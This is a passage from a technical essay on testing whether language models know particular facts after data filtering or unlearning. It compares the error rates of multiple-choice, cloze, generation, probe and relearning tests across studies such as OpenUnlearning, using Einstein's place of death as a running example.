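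False alarms lower the probability that a flagged fact is really known more than misses do, because a filter that works leaves far more unknown facts than known ones. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would lift that probability from 25% to 26%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would lift it to 67%. If a second test with the original error rates also flagged the fact, the probability would reach 50% if the two tests made their mistakes independently, but they often don't. For example, a model that answers "Princeton" because Einstein worked there may do so in both cloze scoring and free generation.

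The error rates also let a researcher estimate how many facts the model knows, though not which ones. If the test flags a share f of the facts, the estimated share that the model knows is

k = (f − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 10%. The correction for guessing is the same formula with a sensitivity of 100% and chance as the false-alarm rate. The estimate is only as accurate as the sensitivity and false-alarm rate used to calculate it. Measuring the false-alarm rate on 100 unknown facts would give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and using 25% instead of 30% would change the estimate from 10% to 17%.

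### Where known cases come from

Researchers can plant invented facts by adding documents that state them to the training data. If they leave out some of the invented facts, one training run is enough, because the model cannot have learned those and they serve as the comparison. But planted documents tend to be cleaner and more repetitive than web text. A retrained model may know a withheld fact from one stray sentence, and a test that detects facts planted in a hundred documents could easily miss that fact. Planting some facts once, some ten times and some a hundred times would show how the test's sensitivity depends on how often a fact appears in the training data.

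Teaching a finished model about invented people by fine-tuning, as the TOFU benchmark does, takes much less compute than pretraining, and no web page can have leaked the facts. However, Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Invented people also have no connections to the rest of the training data, whereas plenty of text links Einstein to Princeton without saying that he died there. A false-alarm rate measured on invented people is therefore probably too low for real ones.

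Unlearned models can supply cases of knowledge that a model has but does not show. However, researchers know about this hidden knowledge only because some other test recovered it. Facts that no test can recover are left out, so all the tests look more sensitive than they are. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that its measure of residual knowledge correlates strongly with the success of attacks that try to extract the forgotten material. The measure is therefore useful for predicting whether such attacks will succeed, but the correlation doesn't establish how much knowledge both the measure and the attacks miss.

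Models that finished training before an event can be used to test ignorance of a real fact. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2024 cannot have read that Robert Prevost became pope in May 2025. But stated cutoff dates are not always reliable, because later fine-tuning may include newer text, and even a model that has read nothing about an event can sometimes guess it from what came before. The method also needs a newer model to show that the test detects the fact when a model knows it, and the newer model may simply be better at answering questions. *LUMOS* used probes about older events for comparison, which keeps the model the same but changes the questions.

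### Many tests on one unlearned model

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuning text replaced the books' names and details with generic ones. Eldan and Russinovich measured the result with a Familiarity score, based on the references to the books that GPT-4 finds in the model's continuations of passages. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

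Lynch and colleagues ran other tests on both models:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell for both models, and the unlearned model stayed below the original |
| Prompts meant to get around a refusal | The unlearned model's Familiarity rose modestly |
| A summary or the opening lines of the books in the prompt | The unlearned model's Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three books | The unlearned model's Familiarity came close to the original model's earlier score |
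| Trivia questions with short answers | The unlearned model did slightly better than the original |
| Trivia questions with two options | The gap between the models shrank greatly |
| Linear probes | Accuracy was the same for both models on easy questions, with a small gap on hard ones |

Translation gave no sign of hidden knowledge, but the original model was so poor in Spanish and Russian that the test could hardly have detected any. The trivia questions were more revealing because the model only had to choose A or B. Familiarity scores depend on words specific to the books, which the unlearning had trained the model to avoid.

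These results don't show how often the tests raise false alarms, because Lynch and colleagues had no model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter. They used the original model and the unlearned model's own score without any intervention as reference points. The wrong options in the easy trivia questions were less plausible and less related to the books, so a model might rule some out without knowing the answers. Probes scored well above the original model's own accuracy on those questions, perhaps because they had learned which options looked plausible. The lack of a never-exposed model also makes the gain from fine-tuning on the books hard to interpret.

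### OpenUnlearning

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, added the missing comparison. They fine-tuned 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B on facts about TOFU's invented authors. Half of the copies learned facts about a chosen group of 20 authors, and the other half did not. All of them also learned about the remaining 180 authors. To stop a test from succeeding merely by recognizing the style of the training text, the researchers varied what the models read:

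| Training text | Models with the facts | Models without the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Questions with correct answers | Nothing about the 20 authors |
| Altered answers | Questions with paraphrased correct answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies | Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

Five learning rates and two stopping points for each kind of text gave 30 models per group. The researchers then scored every model with 12 metrics. Four kinds are enough to follow the results:

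- *Extraction strength* measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. It equals 1 − k/n, where n is the length of the answer in tokens and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that the researcher must supply before the model writes the rest exactly. If each word is a token and the answer is "He died in Princeton", a model that needs "He died in" scores 0.25 and one that needs only "He" scores 0.75.
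- *Exact memorization* is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first when it has the preceding ones.
- *Truth Ratio* compares a paraphrase of the right answer with a similar wrong answer. It is the probability of the right one divided by the sum of the two, so it resembles cloze scoring with two candidates.
- *Membership inference* estimates from the model's predictions whether a text was in its training data.

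A metric's *faithfulness* is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. An AUC of 0.95 means that the model with the facts scores higher in about 855 of the 900 possible pairs.

Dorna and colleagues also measured *robustness*, using about 400 models that they had put through eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that the metric classified as unlearned and that had lost no more than 20% of their general ability. They then made two changes to these models. Quantization stores the parameters with less precision, in this case 4 bits each. It adds no facts, so a rise in the score suggests that the metric had missed some knowledge. Its robustness score is

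Q = min(score before / score after, 1)

The other change was to train the models on the forgotten facts for one pass and compare the gain with that of a model that had never seen them:

R = min(gain of the never-exposed model / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

If a metric rises by 0.2 in the never-exposed model and by 0.4 in the unlearned one, R is 0.5. The researchers combined these scores with harmonic means, which are low when either part is low. These are some of the results:

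| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
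| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength did best overall. Truth Ratio was the most faithful, but it had a low relearning score because many models it had classified as unlearned regained the facts faster than the never-exposed model learned them. The probability of a paraphrased answer barely overstated forgetting in the relearning test, but it was the worst at telling the two groups of models apart. Dorna and colleagues point out that robustness alone is not enough, since a metric that always gave the same score would be perfectly robust but useless.

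Faithfulness matters most for a retrained model, because the robustness tests are for detecting knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. Small differences in the faithfulness column mean little. An AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if the 60 models were independent, and they are not, since they all came from the same pretrained model.

A metric with high faithfulness can also be unreliable for a single fact, since each model's score is an average over 400 questions. Suppose a test flags 40% of the facts in models that know all of them and 30% in models that know none. Over 400 independent questions, the average would rank the two kinds of model correctly more than 99% of the time. But if a model had a 10% chance of knowing a particular fact, a flag would raise that probability only to 13%. A researcher testing whether a retrained model knows where Einstein died therefore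 needs the test's error rates for single facts, which an AUC for whole models does not provide.

### Later rankings

Two studies from 2026 repeated the exercise with other metrics. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 metrics, again on TOFU and Llama 3.2 1B. Their own metric checks whether a model that knows the facts can still read them in the unlearned model's hidden states:

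1. Run a model that has learned all the facts on a question and its answer, and record the log-probability of the key words in the answer.
2. Replace its hidden states at one layer with those of a model trained without the facts, and record how far the log-probability falls.
3. Repeat this with the hidden states of the unlearned model.
4. Divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2, and average over the layers and questions, giving more weight to layers where the fall in step 2 is larger.

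A result of 1 means the unlearned model's hidden states are as uninformative as those of a model that never saw the facts, and 0 means the knowledge is intact. This metric had the highest faithfulness (0.97), ahead of Truth Ratio (0.95). It uses a trained model as the reader, so it doesn't need a fitted probe, which might learn the answers from its labels.

The metric also roughly tracked the share of facts missed by models that had seen only some of the 20 authors, as a test of a leaky filter should. At this model size, a model that had missed 10% of the facts scored 0.15 and one that had missed half scored 0.50. But all these models came from the same pretrained Llama, so their hidden states were probably similar enough to swap. Two models pretrained separately may arrange their hidden states differently, and the swap could then fail even if both knew the facts.

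Robustness rankings changed more than faithfulness did. Truth Ratio fell from third of 12 metrics overall to 16th of 20, mainly because its relearning score dropped from 0.43 to 0.23. Lee and colleagues had replaced the relearning formula with one that also penalizes metrics for rising too little:

R = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

Here a and b are the changes in the unlearned and never-exposed models. This formula is more lenient when the unlearned model recovers faster. With the gains of 0.4 and 0.2 from the earlier example, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.5. The drop must therefore come from models that recovered more slowly or got worse, or from the different set of unlearned models, of which Lee and colleagues had 150.

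Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ranked 13 metrics on a model that reads both images and text. Multiple-choice accuracy had a faithfulness of only 0.60, where 0.50 is chance, and filling in blanks reached 0.63. BLEU, which measures word overlap, ranked first overall, with a faithfulness of 0.91. The most faithful metric, at 0.99, was a statistical test that compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a model that never learned the facts. This test has an advantage, because the models it should identify as lacking the facts are of the same kind as its reference model.

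Truth Ratio's faithfulness was 0.81, down from 0.95 in OpenUnlearning, while answer probability's was 0.92, up from 0.82. The best metric for one set of models and questions may therefore not be the best for another, so researchers should check a test on known cases that resemble their own model and facts.

### Reading knowledge from the weights

In all these studies, the researchers infer what a model knows from its training history. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, instead used networks so small that they could read the knowledge from the weights, the parameters that connect the neurons. Each network has two layers and receives a list of variables that are either true or false. It has to decide whether they satisfy a formula such as

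(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

Each bracket is a clause, which represents a fact. In a trained network, some first-layer neurons have clearly positive weights for the variables of a particular clause, so a researcher can see which clauses the network has learned. Other neurons suppress responses to variables that do not form a complete clause.

The researchers made networks forget one or two clauses in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to get examples of the clause wrong. The task-vector method works out how extra training on the clause would change the weights and then applies the opposite change. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on examples that do not involve the clause. Kodama and colleagues chose settings under which the network stopped recognizing the target clause altogether but still recognized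 the others. They then compared the weights with the original ones and tried to bring the clause back:

| Method | Distance from the original weights | Passes needed to relearn from the clause itself | Networks that recovered it from other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

The distance is 0 if the weights for the clause have the same pattern as before and 1 if they are unrelated. The table gives this distance for the neurons that detect clauses. The last column gives the number of networks that recognized at least 80% of the target examples within 60 passes.

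Testing the networks' answers could not have distinguished the three methods, but inspecting the weights showed that gradient ascent and the task vector had left the clause almost untouched. Relearning speed is only a partial measure. With the distilled network as the never-exposed reference, the savings are 59% for gradient ascent and 41% for the task vector, even though the weights had hardly changed in either case. Training on other clauses separates the methods better, at least when the clauses share no variables. When clauses shared variables, 6% of the distilled networks also recovered the target, perhaps by inferring it from related clauses or from hints in the old network's outputs.

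The distance between weights would not show whether a retrained network still knows a withheld clause. A network that starts from different random weights can store the same clause in different neurons, and its weights would then look unrelated to the original's even if it knew everything the original knew. The control would be a network retrained from a new random start on all the clauses. For the distilled networks, the better evidence that they did not know the clause is that they did not recognize it and, when clauses shared no variables, never recovered it without seeing it.

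### Carrying the results over to retrained models

Researchers who study unlearning usually treat a model retrained without the data as ignorant by definition. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing both the hidden states and the answers of unlearned models with those of such a model. Assuming ignorance is safe for TOFU's invented authors, because the researchers know every document about them. For Einstein's place of death, they are trying to find out whether the retrained model is ignorant, so they cannot assume it. Lee and colleagues' metric has the same limitation, because the model trained without the facts scores 1 by definition and cannot fail. To check a retrained model with this metric, researchers would need to train another on more strictly filtered data.

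A test's sensitivity on unlearned models is also a poor guide to its sensitivity on retrained ones. An unlearned model may have been trained on thousands of documents containing a fact and then trained not to state it, so a test succeeds by getting around the suppression, as Lynch and colleagues' prompts and fine-tuning did. A retrained model has no suppression to get around, and its knowledge may come from one or two documents that the filter missed. A more useful check uses models that were trained on a planted fact once or twice. A test will probably miss many more facts in these models than in TOFU's, which were trained on their facts repeatedly.

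False-alarm rates carry over somewhat better to retrained models, because OpenUnlearning's never-exposed models lack the knowledge for the same reason a successfully retrained model does. However, ten of these 30 models had learned wrong answers about the authors, which a retrained model normally wouldn't have.

Kodama and colleagues show in small networks that a network can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the knowledge. Their results can't show how often this happens in a language model, where nobody can yet read a fact like Einstein's place of death directly from billions of weights. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

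## Why tests disagree about the same model

Two tests of the same model can point in opposite directions. This happened in two recent experiments, one on models trained without the withheld text and one on a model that learned facts and then stopped giving them. Error rates measured on known cases help a researcher decide how far to trust a single test, but they don't explain why two tests disagree.

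### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, which scrambles hidden states on the target topic. On the robust multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking looked like the better safeguard, with a score of 29.49% against 34.68% for the strong filter, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. The order reversed in cloze scoring, where the strong-filter model scored 24.44% and the weak-filter model 26.77%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the circuit-broken models scored slightly higher.

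Some reversals of this kind are only noise. The paper compares four combinations of filters, and the one with the lowest multiple-choice score (33.99%) had the highest cloze score (26.77%). But the four scores in each format differ by at most about 1.2 standard errors.

The results conflicted more sharply when the researchers tried to elicit hidden knowledge from the models. They searched for small changes to the hidden states that made a model answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then applied those changes during the test. The filtered models did much better than the researchers expected on multiple choice, but the changes had no such effect on cloze scoring. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the models had learned general strategies for answering multiple-choice questions, which can raise a score without knowledge of the topic.

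The explanation is plausible. A single change found on 32 questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others, so it must have helped the model use something it already had. If that were knowledge of biology, the cloze scores should have risen too. But the cloze version detects less knowledge, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36.34% on it. A change that brought out a little biology might raise the multiple-choice score but not the cloze score. To find out which happened, the researchers could apply the same changes while showing the model the options without the questions. If the score still rises, the model is getting better at guessing.

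### The answer in the prompt

The same team also tested whether filtered models could use the missing facts when given them. They used the 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question and the options. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

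The filtered models scored near chance closed-book but nearly as well as the unfiltered model open-book. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it combines stored knowledge with what it reads. The circuit-broken models did badly even when given the abstract. After further training on the topic, they too could use the abstract.

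Researchers measuring knowledge can use the open-book test to check the closed-book one. If a model answers correctly when given the passage, it can read the vocabulary and handle the format, so its closed-book failure probably reflects missing facts. If it fails even with the answer in the prompt, it would have failed the closed-book test whether or not it knew the fact. The check is imperfect because a model can sometimes match words in the passage to words in an option without understanding either.

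This suggests why circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple choice, a result that O'Brien and colleagues report without explaining. A filtered model can still compare the four options, so it gains some points from general biology knowledge and careless wording. A circuit-broken model loses those points too, because its ability to read the options is disrupted. Cloze scoring removes the options, so the filtered model loses most of that gain.

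The strong-filter model still scored ten points above chance on the robust questions. In the closed-book test on the new questions, whose options were meant to be similar in length, the filtered models scored barely above chance. This is consistent with the ten points coming largely from cues in the older benchmark. But the new questions were also meant to be hard for non-experts, so the scores may be lower partly because general biology helps less with them.

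### Facts that no question could elicit

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that asking a model questions and measuring its probabilities gave conflicting results. They taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, one at a time, with each lesson starting from the model produced by the last. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

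In one version of the experiment, the training text for each fact was a single sentence repeated in two formats. In the other, it was 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The researchers then asked new questions, some of which only required the model to state the fact while others required it to apply the fact or combine it with something else. Before any training, the model got 4% of the questions right. With the fact in the prompt, it got 91%. After the twentieth fact, the two versions looked like this:

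| Training text for every fact | Accuracy on the first 19 facts | Accuracy with a second set of facts | Cases that failed every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, repeated | 1% | 2.9% | 54 |
| 24 varied examples | 46% | 36.8% | 3 |

A case is one fact in one of three training runs. For each case, O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact, and expressed what was left as a share of the original gain:

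signal left = (log-probability now − log-probability before learning) / (log-probability just after learning − log-probability before learning)

In the 54 cases where the model failed every question, the median signal left was 69%. The wrong answers help explain how the model could fail while the signal remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The old fact still affected the model's predictions, but the model often answered with material from a newer one.

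O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as lost access rather than erasure, but call that interpretation indirect. It rests on one sentence per fact, and they did not show that anyone could recover the answers, for example with a linear probe. They also checked whether the model had become worse at everything. Its average score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, yet it still answered 77.4% of the harder questions correctly when the fact was in the prompt. But they ran both checks on the models trained with varied examples, while the 54 failures come from the models trained on repeated sentences, which may have been more badly damaged.

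A retrained model could end up in a similar state if it read one obituary of Einstein that the filtering missed early in pretraining, then billions of tokens of other text. The experiment covers only 20 short lessons, so it is unknown whether a trace of the obituary would survive that long.

### What separates the tests

Tests differ in how much of the answer they supply. Choosing among four equally plausible options takes 2 bits of information. If Einstein could have died in any of 1,024 towns, writing the right one would take 10 bits. If a retrained model has learned only that he died in New Jersey, and 32 of those towns are there, it has 5 of the 10 bits. That is enough to choose correctly whenever only one option is in New Jersey, but the model will write the right town only about 3% of the time. Both scores are accurate, and they differ because the model has learned only part of the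 fact.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the outside models that O'Brien and colleagues tested, scored 64.63% on the robust multiple-choice questions and 46.28% on the cloze version. Corrected for guessing, those scores correspond to knowing 53% and 28% of the answers. Some of the gap may exist because the two sets contain different questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) avoids this problem by testing chatbots on the same 150 news questions with five options and with none. Accuracy was lower without options, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. These chatbots search the web, so the test measures more than stored knowledge, and guessing accounts for some of the gap. A chatbot that could answer 70% of the questions without options would score 76% with five options by guessing the rest.

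Tests also disagree because multiple choice and cloze scoring only require the model to favour the right answer over a few others, while free generation requires it to produce the answer unaided. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models struggled to write answers to reversed questions, the equivalent of asking "Who died in Princeton?" instead of "Where did Einstein die?" When the models could choose from four options, they did as well as on direct questions. The options probably help because the model can recall where each of the four people died and pick the one who died in Princeton.

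Using a fact is even harder than stating it. O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer both strictly and leniently, and an answer that stated the fact without resolving the question passed only the lenient grading. For example, when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply only that the metal melts below −10 °C. Right after a lesson with repeated sentences, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, compared with 3 to 4 points higher after a lesson with varied examples. A linear probe doesn't require the model to answer, so *Inside-Out* could use one to find right answers that a model had not written in 1,000 attempts.

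Whether the score is graded or all-or-nothing matters just as much. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens, and learning the fact raises their average log-probability from −3.0 to −0.2. Later training leaves 69% of that gain, so the average is now about −1.1. The probability of the whole sentence has fallen from 20% to 0.02%, so the model will almost never write it, but the sentence is still about five million times more probable than before the model learned the fact. A right-or-wrong score therefore drops to zero, even though a graded score still detects the remaining gain.

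All-or-nothing scores also stop falling once they reach chance. Rathi and Radford's filters therefore looked equally effective on multiple-choice tests, but when the models' loss on medical articles was converted into equivalent compute, document filtering and token removal differed by a factor of more than 200.

A model can seem to store more facts than it can recall partly because the two scores combine questions differently. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model, if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model answers all four of their questions about it, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning first. Across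 models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. A model that passed each task or question 90% of the time, independently, would pass at least one of two 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but the scoring rule could still explain some of the reported gap.

A model can know a fact but fail to show it in an unfamiliar test format. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of a set of legal questions when it saw only the options. A retrained base model with a similar habit could write "Princeton" when asked directly but choose the wrong letter on a multiple-choice test. Practice with the format raised the score of O'Brien and colleagues' weak-filter model by only about two points, so unfamiliarity with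 the format explains little of that model's result.

The same legal questions illustrate the last difference, which is the baseline. Llama scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, apparently better than chance, because the right answer happened to be A 29% of the time. The score that such a habit earns is

habit score = sum over letters of (share of the model's answers × share of right answers)

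Subtracting it left Llama only half a point above its habit. The paper also warns against reusing a floor from another model. The researchers had filtered one set of questions until one model could not find the answers from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 could still find 51.5% of them that way. O'Brien and colleagues' robust questions, which they screened with three models, may have the same weakness.

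O'Neill and colleagues' 69% also depends on its baseline. They set zero at the original model, which had learned none of the 20 facts. Training on 19 other invented statements could make a twentieth more probable because it has the same form. A model that had learned the other 19 facts would be a stricter baseline, and the remaining signal might be lower against it.

### How each test goes wrong

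These differences lead to characteristic errors, which the table sorts into false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (missed knowledge).

| Test | Main cause of a false positive | Main cause of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The options contain a shortcut, or partial knowledge rules out all but one | The model cannot handle the format or favours one letter |
| Cloze scoring | The right answer is a more common phrase than its rivals | The model would word the answer differently |
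| Free generation | The researcher takes the best of many samples, or the grader is too lenient | A more popular or more recent answer comes out instead |
| Reworded and indirect questions | Other clues in the question lead to the answer | The model lacks the extra step or learned the fact in the other direction |
| Probability of one statement | Related text makes the sentence more probable | The model learned the fact in other words or another language |
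| Linear probe | The probe learns the answers from its labels | The hidden states for that prompt do not carry the fact in a form that a linear probe can read |
| Relearning speed | Related knowledge makes the fact easy to learn | Something else slows learning, as suppression did in Glarou and Jaggi's models |

Knowing that Einstein worked in Princeton can produce a false positive in every row, so agreement among tests doesn't rule it out.

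### Three patterns for the Einstein fact

Suppose a retrained model and a never-exposed model, trained without any page that mentions Einstein, both take tests on where he died.

In one pattern, the retrained model answers a question about Einstein by choosing Princeton over Berlin, Zurich and Bern, whatever the order of the options, but its cloze score is no better than the never-exposed model's. The answer is a single common word, so awkward wording is unlikely to have lowered the cloze score. More likely, the model chose Princeton because it was the only American town. The researcher can test this by asking the same question with Princeton, New York, Chicago and Pasadena as the options. All four are American, and Einstein spent time in Pasadena as a visiting scientist. If the model chooses Princeton no more often than the never-exposed model does, the first result came from a shortcut.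 If it still reliably chooses Princeton, it has learned something that connects Einstein with the town, and the cloze test failed to detect it.

The second pattern resembles O'Neill and colleagues' result. The retrained model gives "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" a clearly higher probability than the never-exposed model does, but no question elicits the answer. The retrained model may hold a trace of the fact, or it may only associate the two names. To tell which, the researcher can compare the models on a false sentence with the same names, such as "Albert Einstein was married in Princeton". If both sentences gain about the same amount, the association is enough to explain the result. If only the true one gains, the model probably has information about his death. To test whether the model can produce that information, the researcher can use Calderon and colleagues' method and give both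 models the opening of an obituary, cut off just before the town. The never-exposed model is needed for comparison because the obituary may mention a Princeton hospital or a house nearby, which could let a model guess the town.

The third pattern is the reverse of the first. The retrained model often writes "Princeton" when asked where Einstein died, much more often than the never-exposed model, but does no better than chance on multiple choice. The most useful next step is the open-book check, in which the researcher puts "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" in the prompt and asks the multiple-choice question again. If the model still picks the wrong letter, it can't handle the format, and its multiple-choice score is no evidence against the written answer. If it now picks Princeton, the format was not the obstacle and the written answer needs checking. The model may write "Princeton" in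 reply to any question about Einstein and a place, which the researcher can test by asking where he was married.
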